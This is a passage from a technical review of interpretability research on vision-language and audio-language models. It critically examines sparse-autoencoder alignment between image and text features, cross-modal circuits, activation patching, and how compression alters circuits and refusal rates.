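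All three measures converged at around layer 18. In earlier layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens less accurately and used more latents to do so, and the latents' labels matched the pictures less often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the model has fully mapped visual information onto language features by around layer 18.

"Fully" is too strong for this evidence. An image counts as a match if one label in three fits, and a photograph of a kitchen contains dozens of things that a label could fit by chance. Checking each image's labels against a different image would show how often this happens, but the paper describes no such control. A match also gives no information about the many other latents active across the image.

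The setup also favours shared features, because the language model couldn't change and the projector had to express visual information in a form the model could already use. The combined model answered 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose training also changed its language model. LLaVA's language model is larger, which probably explains some of the gap. A language model that can adapt to images might align them with text earlier, or might develop visual features that no text dictionary contains. Venhoff and colleagues leave such models to future work.

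### Training a projector to fit a text dictionary

The convergence doesn't happen in every language model, even with the same kind of setup. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurements with two sizes of Gemma 2 and with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Image tokens came to resemble text in the last layers of both Gemma models, but not in any layer of LLaMA, where the reconstruction error and the number of active latents stayed high and the match rate stayed low.

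The researchers then trained the projector to produce image tokens that a text SAE could rebuild. Their method, called VISTA, adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \big\|\text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\big\|_2^2$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the right answer or caption. In the second term, $e^l$ is an image token's vector at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies, which here is the first five layers. The vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay fixed.

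With the extra term, image tokens resembled text as early as the first layer in every language model. The match rate roughly tripled on average in the smaller Gemma with the DINOv2 encoder. LLaMA's match rates rose to about Gemma's level. The rate also held up on 500 images that differed in style from the training photographs.

The extra training term doesn't guarantee the higher match rate. It rewards any vector that the SAE can reconstruct, so a projector could satisfy it by mapping images of cats to a mixture of latents for legal contracts. The labels fit because the model also has to describe the image correctly. Kravets and colleagues also changed the model's descriptions by editing text features at selected image tokens, which suggests that the model uses those features.

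However, VISTA shows only that training for this alignment can produce it, not that ordinary models have it. The LLaMA result without the extra term is evidence that some don't.

Forcing the alignment also lowered accuracy in some models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GQA without and with the extra term. DINOv2 and I-JEPA are encoders that learn from images without captions.

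| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 42.95 → 41.00 | 43.50 → 42.10 | 40.46 → 39.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.62 → 44.16 | 47.43 → 47.27 | 44.85 → 42.44 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 41.31 → 44.47 | 41.03 → 51.61 | 39.64 → 44.46 |

Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint strains the capacity of small models. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also lost accuracy on this test with all three encoders, while the slightly smaller LLaMA gained. Perhaps the ordinary projector had learned a poor mapping into LLaMA, so the constraint helped. In Gemma, the constraint may have removed visual detail that the text dictionary had no latents for.

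A latent that matches an object in the image can also be most active outside that object. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's latent lay inside the box marking the object. In the smaller Gemma, it did in 92.7% of cases with DINOv2, 70.2% with I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP. If the boxes covered a fifth of the image on average, a randomly chosen token would land inside the box about 20% of the time. So with CLIP, a matching label may describe what is in the image as a whole but not what a particular token represents.

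### Latents that respond to unrelated images and words

Researchers can also train an SAE on image and text tokens together and see which latents respond to both. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, did this at four layers of an unmodified vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. For each latent, they collected the image regions and caption words that activated it most. One model described the image regions, and a second model summarised the images and the words separately, then scored how well the two summaries agreed. Liao and colleagues counted any score above zero as consistent.

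| Standard SAE | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 77.2% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Images only | 17.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Text only | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| Consistent, as a share of those for both | 29.4% | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

Most latents had a meaning in both images and text, but the two meanings did not agree for about two-thirds of these. Responding to both kinds of input is therefore weak evidence of a shared feature. One latent, from a modified SAE described below, was active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another was active on descriptions of Pomeranian dogs and on pictures of city skylines. The meanings matched for some latents, including one that responded to dogs in both images and text.

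Liao and colleagues tried to improve consistency by using the structure of images. They grouped image patches into regions by how strongly the patches attended to one another and how close together they were. They added two penalties that apply only to image tokens. One discourages a latent from being active in many regions, and the other encourages all the patches in a region to share a few latents.

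The rate of agreement rose at every layer, by 4.3 percentage points at layer 5 and 1.1 at layer 20. But fewer latents responded to both images and text. At layer 15, their share fell from 68.1% to 40.4%. Multiplying this share by the rate of agreement at the same layer gives the share of all labelled latents that have consistent meanings.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
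| Standard SAE | 22.7% | 25.2% | 21.9% | 20.2% |
| SAE with the added penalties | 24.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% | 17.5% |

The penalties made latents for both kinds of input somewhat more reliable, but at three of the four layers, a smaller share of latents was consistent.

The labelling may have missed some shared features. One latent responded to the words "Big Ben". A single model that summarised the latent's image regions directly found nothing in common between them, while the two-step method produced the description "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". Judges could reasonably disagree about whether that description is consistent with Big Ben. The real share of consistent latents could be higher than the table suggests, but it would have to be much higher for most latents to have the same meaning in text and images.

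### How an SAE can split one concept into two

A latent that responds only to images may also be a product of how the SAE was trained. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied this in CLIP and three similar models, which produce one vector for each picture and one for each caption. They let a concept have different directions in the two kinds of vector:

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

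Here $x$ is the vector for a picture, $y$ is the vector for its caption, and $z_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present in both. The concept's direction is $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in text. Earlier attempts to align images and text implicitly assumed that $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ were the same.

Lee and colleagues tested that assumption by training one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors. They looked for pairs of latents that tended to be active on the same picture and caption, then measured the cosine distance between their directions, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. In CLIP, two latents for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a distance of 0.42, or an angle of about 55 degrees. In all four models, the distances were centred above zero even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8.

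Now suppose that a single SAE has to represent both baseball directions. If it uses one latent pointing halfway between them, the best reconstruction in each case leaves an error of

$$\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.58}{2} = 0.21,$$

or 21% of the squared length. With two latents, the error is zero. The limit on active latents doesn't discourage the split, because each picture or caption still activates only one of the two. An SAE with enough latents will therefore tend to learn one baseball latent for images and another for text, even though the model represents the same concept in both.

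Having too few latents can cause the opposite error. Lee and colleagues show that an SAE with fewer than two latents per concept has to merge some directions, which may make image and text features look more alike than they are. Counting shared latents could therefore give different results for a small dictionary and a large one trained on the same model.

Some of the measured distance may be noise, because two SAEs trained separately on the same images wouldn't learn identical directions either. Comparing the image–text distances with the distances between two such SAEs would show how much of the distance comes from the difference between images and text.

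Changing how the SAE chooses its latents also changes the result. A standard SAE chooses them all in one step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE based on matching pursuit, which chooses one latent, subtracts its contribution and then chooses the next from what remains. In CLIP and three other vision-language models, many latents in standard SAEs were active only for images or only for text. The matching-pursuit SAE tended to use such latents in its early steps and shared ones later. For a picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah", it could start with different latents and end with the same zebra latent. This suggests that the separation between images and text in a standard SAE is partly due to how it chooses latents.

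One could also train an SAE for agreement directly, by penalising it when a picture and its caption activate different latents. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, this worsens reconstruction when the underlying directions differ. They instead keep separate SAEs for images and text and match the latents afterwards, which improved reconstruction and made it easier to find the right picture for a caption. *SAVERA* (2026) uses a shared encoder with a separate decoder for each kind of representation, so the same latent can write in different directions. But its training also rewards agreement between images and captions, so, as with VISTA, agreement found afterwards doesn't show that the original model had it.

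These splitting results come from models that reduce each picture to one vector, whereas a language model receives hundreds of image tokens and changes them at every layer. The argument about reconstruction still applies to any single SAE trained on both images and text, including the ones for Qwen2.5-VL. It could explain why many of their latents respond only to images, but not why one latent would respond to both pugs and umpires.

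### Alignment that hides visual detail

Image tokens can also resemble text without sharing its concepts. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that vision-language models align images with text too closely, which makes them describe objects that aren't there. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. From a large set of captions, they calculated the directions along which text vectors vary most, known as principal components. They then measured how much of an image token $v$ lies along those directions:

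$$\text{Align} = \frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i\big\|}{\|v-m\|}$$

Here $m$ is the average text vector and $k_1, \dots, k_K$ are the text directions. A score of 1 means that $v-m$ lies entirely in their span. The score depends on how many directions the researcher includes. With 1,000 directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, even a random vector would score about 0.5.

Alignment was high in the early and middle layers but dropped considerably when the researchers left out the top few directions. Those directions were nearly the same for several text datasets, so they probably capture general properties of text more than specific concepts such as "dog".

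This seems to contradict the finding that image tokens match text features only from about layer 18 of Gemma, but the two results use different measures. An image token can lie entirely within the space that text uses and still be an unusual combination of text features, which an SAE would need many latents to reconstruct. The language models also differ, and Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs frozen.

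Saini and colleagues then removed the top text directions from the image tokens and trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object. This classifier did better at every layer than one trained on the unmodified tokens. Removing directions can't add information, so the visual detail must already have been in the tokens, and the top text directions apparently made it harder for a linear classifier to use.

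Removing these directions also changed what the models wrote, without further training. The share of Qwen's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, while the share of real objects it mentioned stayed at about 67%. For LLaVA, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. On POPE, which asks whether given objects are in a picture, both models improved by only about one point.

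Using text dictionaries to interpret images is risky because some of the resemblance between image and text representations may come from directions that carry little information about the picture. Closer alignment could then make image tokens easier to label but the labels less informative. Gemma's loss of accuracy under VISTA is compatible with this explanation, which Kravets and colleagues didn't test.

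### Speech and other sounds

All of these results are about images and may not carry over to audio. An SAE trained on a speech encoder alone can identify features of sound, but it can't show whether a language model uses the same features for text. Testing this requires a model that processes audio and text tokens in the same layers. Researchers could apply an SAE trained on text to the audio tokens and measure reconstruction error, active latents and matching labels, as Venhoff and colleagues did for images.

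The match rate would need to be measured over whole words or sounds instead of single tokens. A spoken "France" may take about a dozen audio tokens, and the model may not identify the word until the last few, so a text latent for France could still be a shared feature even if it is inactive on the first ten.

Speech also makes it hard to tell shared concepts from transcription. A model could convert spoken words into something close to written text, which would then activate text latents. Comparing the sound of a dog barking with the word "dog" would be a better test, because a bark has no exact transcript. Comparing "sea" with "see" would help separate latents for meaning from latents for pronunciation. Testing several voices would help show whether a latent that seems to track a word is instead tracking one speaker.

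The layer matters as well. Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder, and its early layers seem to do the encoding, so a poor match between audio and text latents in those layers could simply mean that the model hasn't finished processing the sound.

### Whether experts divide by modality

The open models in these studies are all dense, so the results don't show whether a mixture-of-experts model sends images and text to different experts. Counting each expert's tokens would be misleading, because a picture usually takes up far more tokens than its caption. Suppose a picture has 1,000 tokens and its caption has 10, and the router sends an expert 10% of each. The expert receives 100 image tokens and one text token, so 99% of its input is visual even though it gets the same share of both. It would be fairer to apply the OLMoE team's specialisation formula to image tokens and text tokens separately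 and compare the two shares, which are both 10% in this example.

Load balancing limits how far experts can specialise in images or text. If 90% of the tokens in a training batch come from images and all 128 experts must receive equal shares, at most 12 experts can handle text alone. In models with a shared expert, such as Gemma 4 26B-A4B, only the routed experts could specialise this way.

In text models, routers tend to send tokens with similar hidden states to the same experts. If image tokens become more like text in later layers, as they did in Gemma 2, image and text tokens should use different experts early on and share more of them later. Bandarkar and colleagues found a related pattern for languages, which shared the most experts in the middle layers. For images this is only a prediction, and the high early alignment that Saini and colleagues measured could be evidence against it.

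Even if images and text use the same expert, they may activate different neurons inside it. Zhuo and colleagues' method of dividing a latent's activation among experts would give a more precise test. Researchers could take a latent active on both the word "dog" and a picture of a dog, and check which experts contribute to it each time. If the same experts and neurons produced it both times, that would suggest the model shares some of the computation as well as the resulting feature. If different experts produced it, a text dictionary could still label the picture correctly, but an explanation of how the model recognises the word would not explain how it recognises the picture.

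## Patching and circuit tracing with image and audio inputs

Patching between two pictures is harder than patching between text prompts about France and Italy, because replacing a puppy with a goat can change all 256 image tokens in Gemma 3 4B. The researcher has to find a suitable pair of pictures and decide which positions correspond.

### Pairs of pictures that differ in one meaning

An early patching study of BLIP, a vision-language model, added random noise to the image's vectors so that it didn't need a second picture. But noise gives the model inputs unlike its normal ones, as it does with text. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) used pairs of real photographs instead. One pair shows a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass, and another shows a happy face and an angry one. The model answers the same question about both pictures in a pair, such as "Is this person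 feeling happy or angry?"

They patched activations only at text positions, which line up exactly because the question is identical in both runs. These patches show where information about the picture reaches the text, but not how the model processes the image tokens. Patching the image tokens would be harder to interpret. If the first picture has a cup at the top left and the second has a bowl at the bottom right, copying the top-left activations from the first run into the second would add the cup without removing the bowl.

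In BLIP, the photograph pairs produced large effects in the middle feed-forward layers, while noise produced them only in the last. Changing words in the question also pointed to the middle layers, as did earlier research on text models, and Golovanevsky and colleagues take this agreement as evidence for the pairs. The noise result isn't necessarily wrong, though, because there was no known circuit to check the methods against.

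Paired photographs can also differ in background, though the researchers argue that this difference has little effect on image encoders. To make more closely matched pairs, they used an image generator to repaint part of a photograph, for example replacing the sand a man was sitting on with a chair. Patching BLIP with these pairs gave results very similar to those from pairs of separate photographs. But image generators can introduce errors, such as extra fingers.

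Some attention heads had large effects on all three datasets, whether the researchers changed the image or the text. This suggests that the model uses some of the same components for images and text.

### Whether text and images use the same circuit

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this by giving Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B the same tasks in words and in pictures. In the counting task, for example, a model sees either a list of objects or a picture of them and has to say how many are trees. The other tasks were arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

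For each task and format, they ranked attention heads and neurons with a five-step version of attribution patching. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked components that reached 80% faithfulness, defined as

$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to another prompt. $LD_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model. For $LD_{\text{circuit}}$, every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the other prompt, and for $LD_{\text{none}}$, all components do. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%.

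The researchers divided each circuit by position. The data positions hold the list or the picture, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the answer begins. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU), then corrected it for chance:

$$\text{NIoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

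The correction is small for circuits of this size. Two circuits chosen at random from the same set of components, one containing 7% of them and the other 15%, would have an IoU of about 0.05.

| Positions | Corrected overlap | Effect of swapping components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0 | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Little change |
| Generation | 38% | Little change |

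The swap test ran a text prompt with the text circuit, but at one group of positions it kept the image circuit's components instead. The reverse test ran an image prompt with the image circuit and kept the text circuit's components at one group of positions. Image tokens don't match words one-to-one, so the comparison at the data positions ignored position and covered only which heads and neurons each circuit used.

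Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components do similar work once the model reaches the question. Another possible explanation is that swapped circuits work well because they keep the few components that matter most. The shared 12% could include these, since the overlap counts every component equally. Repeating the swap without the shared components would distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the overlap between two text circuits found on different halves of the prompts would also help, since gradient estimates add some noise to the ranking.

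Even so, neither the overlap nor the swap gave any sign of a common mechanism at the data positions. A circuit found on text prompts may therefore explain how a model processes a question about a picture, but probably not how it processes the picture itself.

### Feeding later image representations back

The models were more accurate on text than on images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image tokens come to resemble the matching words only after later token positions have already copied information from them. They tested this with back-patching: they ran the model once, saved the image tokens' activations from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run.

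This raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap. Pixtral-12B's 17.8-point gain in judging the mood of a scene accounted for about a quarter of the total improvement across models and tasks. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

These figures are probably too high because the researchers tried many pairs of source and destination layers and reported the best. In a 48-layer model, their search would cover roughly 1,700 settings, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing among them.

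Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra computation, which might improve accuracy by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of comparisons. But text accuracy was often already near its maximum. Qwen2-7B-VL solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text, compared with 67.6% in pictures, so extra computation could hardly have improved its text score. The control therefore doesn't rule out extra computation as the explanation. Repeating the back-patching several times usually lowered accuracy, so any benefit of extra computation has limits.

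### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3 4B

These circuits identify heads and neurons but not what they represent. Yang and colleagues instead built attribution graphs of latents, starting with a transcoder for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 language-model layers. Each transcoder has 163,840 latents, at most 48 of which are active on any token.

They trained the transcoders on 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 examples that pair an image with questions and answers. Although 60% of the examples include an image, image tokens make up only about a sixth of the total, because each image accounts for 256 tokens. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors.

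Transcoders trained on this mixture left less variance unexplained at every layer than transcoders trained only on text. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain. However, they tested each set of transcoders on the kind of data it was trained on, so the difference may arise because image tokens are easier to reconstruct than text. Testing both sets on the same images would show how much the multimodal training helped.

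To build a graph, they extended the circuit-tracer library to handle image tokens that attend in both directions. The graph traces influence back from up to ten likely output tokens. It keeps at most 7,500 latents, although a picture alone can have nearly 418,000 active across all layers and image tokens. Pruning then drops the weaker latents while preserving 80% of the total influence among nodes and 98% among edges, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 latents. Computing one graph takes about 20 minutes on a single H100, and collecting examples to label its latents takes another 20 hours.

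People then do most of the interpretation, labeling each latent from the pictures and passages that activate it most and grouping latents that seem to have the same function. For some graphs, the researchers added a small set of related pictures to the collection, such as 30 of sea otters. This made the latents easier to label, but it could also bias the labels. For example, a latent for wet brown animals could be mislabeled as one for sea otters if the collection contained enough sea otter pictures to fill its top examples.

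The researchers also made heat maps from the vision encoder's attention to show which part of a picture each image token draws information from. These maps sometimes missed the relevant region. There is only one map per image token, so two latents that are active on the same token get the same map, even if one responds to colour and the other to shape.

### The circuits and how the researchers tested them

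When the model receives a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", latents for planets in general activate more specific ones, which then activate a latent that responds to both the word "Mars" and pictures of the planet. The planet latents also activate latents for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. A picture of a sea otter activates a latent for sea lions and one for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea cucumbers.

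Yang and colleagues found latents that combine visual and verbal meaning mainly from about layer 20 onward. The graph for a picture of a simple sum is a partial exception, because some early latents already represented numerals. Latents for the result, 3, were also active in the middle layers. The researchers say it's hard to tell whether such latents help compute the answer or only represent it once the model has found it.

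In their most direct test, they ran the model on the picture of Mars, suppressed the visual latents for Mars in the middle layers, and activated latents from the graph for a picture of Earth. The later latents and the final output then changed to match Earth. This shows that these latents can control the answer, but the paper gives no success rate over many pictures and no comparison with random latents.

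The Mars experiment tested the graph in a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, whereas Ameisen and colleagues tested their text graphs in the original model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the graph describes the modified version than that it describes Gemma itself.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph starts with the image tokens, after the vision encoder has finished. If the encoder fails to pass on a detail, the graph can only show that no latent represents it. The researchers ran into this problem with a picture of a six-fingered hand. Gemma answered five, and the logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

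In the graph, latents for a hand's appearance led directly to latents for the number five, so the model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like. Yang and colleagues report in their appendix that they found no latent for six, but in the main text they describe features for "6" that stronger hand features suppressed. These accounts imply different faults, because suppression requires the model to have represented the number. The appendix leaves open whether the encoder lost the sixth finger or the language model ignored it. Probing the image tokens for the number of fingers could help settle this.

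As in text graphs, frozen attention also hides why tokens attend where they do. With pictures, working out where to attend can be most of the task. Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of six people and asks what colour hat the person on the left is wearing. Once the model attends to the right image tokens, naming the colour may be easy. The graph would show colour information flowing from those tokens, but not how the words "on the left" directed attention to them.

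### Changing only the instruction to a robot

Researchers can avoid mismatched pictures by keeping the picture and changing the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* does this for two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both take camera images and a written instruction, and a separate action module turns these into movements. The study used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks. For each moment, the researchers replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

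One robotics study patched activations inside the model's action module, where positions hold planned movements and line up even if the instruction changes length. The study measured how closely the model's prediction matched the original demonstration, so the result shows whether the wording influences the movement, but not whether the robot follows the new instruction correctly.

In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same estimated effect as using a synonym for the right one, perhaps because the model got most of what it needed from the camera images. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in both models, mostly in early layers.

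These estimates come from attribution patching, and the researchers checked them by patching selected layers. The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. Some of the worst errors involved directions, where the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive but the measured effects were strongly negative. The finding about directions is therefore much better supported in GR00T than in π0.5.

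### Compressed vision-language models

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, so a circuit found in the original may not describe the version that people use. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared two kinds of compression in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Pruning set half of the weights to zero, and quantization stored each weight in four bits. The researchers compressed only the vision encoder and the part that connects it to the language model.

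They used 672 pairs of pictures that differ in an object's colour or relative size, and patched each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs from the run on the original picture into the run on the altered one. They then compared which 25 components were most important, and which 25 least, before and after compression. They also trained crosscoders, dictionaries that represent two models with one set of latents but give each latent a separate direction in each model. The first two rows below show the paper's overlap scores converted to approximate counts.

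| | Pruned (BLIP / LLaVA) | Quantized (BLIP / LLaVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept among the 25 most important components | 21 / 22 | 22 / 22 |
| Kept among the 25 least important components | 18 / 15 | 7 / 5 |
| Share of latents found in both models | 98% / 92% | 64% / 76% |
| Average cosine similarity of shared latents | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly preserves circuits, while quantization replaces many of them. Their evidence for the difference comes largely from the least important components, whose order could easily change because their effects are small. Both methods kept nearly all of the most important components, though pruning preserved the order of the top 25 better, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for quantization.

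The crosscoder results are also uncertain. The researchers trained on 70% of the 672 pairs, fewer than 1,000 pictures, and took one vector from each. Even the smallest dictionary had 3,072 latents. With so few examples, many latents may describe particular pictures instead of general features.

They then studied refusals in a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-13B, using 420 harmful requests that each had a harmless counterpart. The original model coherently refused 39.0% of the harmful requests. Quantization lowered this to 33.9%, and pruning half of the weights lowered it to 22.0%. Pruning also lowered the compliance rate, from 61.0% to 56.1%, because the pruned model gave incoherent answers to another 22.0% of the requests.

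Patching scores didn't predict which components the model needed in order to refuse requests. Patching suggested that the connector between the vision encoder and the language model mattered most, but the model still refused 35.8% of the requests when the researchers pruned half of the weights in the connector alone. Pruning the 30 components with the highest patching scores gave a refusal rate of 32.5%, almost the same as the 32.6% from pruning 30 random components.

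This comparison is weaker than it looks. The test covered only 81 components, so a random set of 30 would include about 11 of the top 30 on average. A component may also still work after half of its weights are pruned.

### Patching audio language models

At least six studies, all from 2026, have used activation patching on language models with audio input. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) replaced recordings with silence of the same length, so the number of audio tokens stayed the same. They asked five models about the animal, emotion, language or speaker's gender in a recording, then restored activations at the text positions.

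In two Qwen models, restoring all the text positions had almost no effect until about layer 18, so information about the sound seems to reach the text late. In two DeSTA models, the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, the effect reached its maximum earlier for some questions.

Chen and colleagues also found the strongest effects at the last token before the answer, which they call an information bottleneck. This is partly unavoidable because the model computes the answer from that token, so restoring its activation after the last layer must restore the prediction. The layer at which the effect appears is more informative. Replacing the recording with silence also removes everything in it, so the test can't separate the effect of a speaker's gender from the effect of someone speaking at all.

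In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' method to Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using pairs of speech recordings that differ in one fact, such as whether stations are open or closed. Text and audio circuits overlapped by 0.54 to 0.68 at the query positions, compared with 12% for text and image circuits. One likely reason for the higher overlap is that the recordings were sentences read aloud, which the models could turn into something close to text. At the data positions, the overlap was about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio but above 0.40 in Ultravox, so the two models process speech differently.

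When speech and text contradicted each other, both models usually followed the text, although Qwen2-Audio showed little preference when the speech came last. Disabling the text circuit in Qwen2-Audio raised the share of answers that followed the speech from 0.33–0.44 to 0.67–0.85, so the model had kept the spoken information even when it answered from the text. Back-patching the audio tokens raised the average share from 0.35 to 0.46.

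Other studies avoid the problem of aligning two recordings by using the same one in both runs. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) changes the event that the model must find in a recording by changing the question. Patching at the words that name the event moved the answer towards the clean run's target in early and middle layers. For the event's start time, patching at the last token did so only in the final layers.

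*Beyond Text Following* (2026) also studies conflicts between sound and text. Patching the answer position recovered the answer that the audio supports in 81% of cases on average, while patching the audio positions never did. Both runs contain the same audio, so patching the audio positions had nothing to restore, and the result doesn't show that those positions are unimportant. The design can show where the model chooses between sound and text but not how it processes the sound.

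*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) examines how models recall sounds from earlier in a conversation. The researchers took the last token's activation from a successful run and inserted it into a failed run. This worked well in the middle and upper layers of two Qwen models, but inserting it eight layers below the best layer for reading out the sound improved accuracy by at most seven points. Both runs had the same correct answer, so the patch may have supplied that answer rather than a memory of the sound. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation in their binding experiments by using an answer that was not in the original list.

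*Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies prosody, such as whether a sentence sounds like a question or a statement. Patching the answer position at layer 26 of a Qwen model shifted its answer in the expected direction, but patching the same position at layer 1 had almost no effect. Patching every position gave inconsistent results and sometimes shifted the answer the wrong way, which the researchers say is expected when a patch replaces so many activations. Such a patch could also mix sounds from different moments if the recordings differ in timing.
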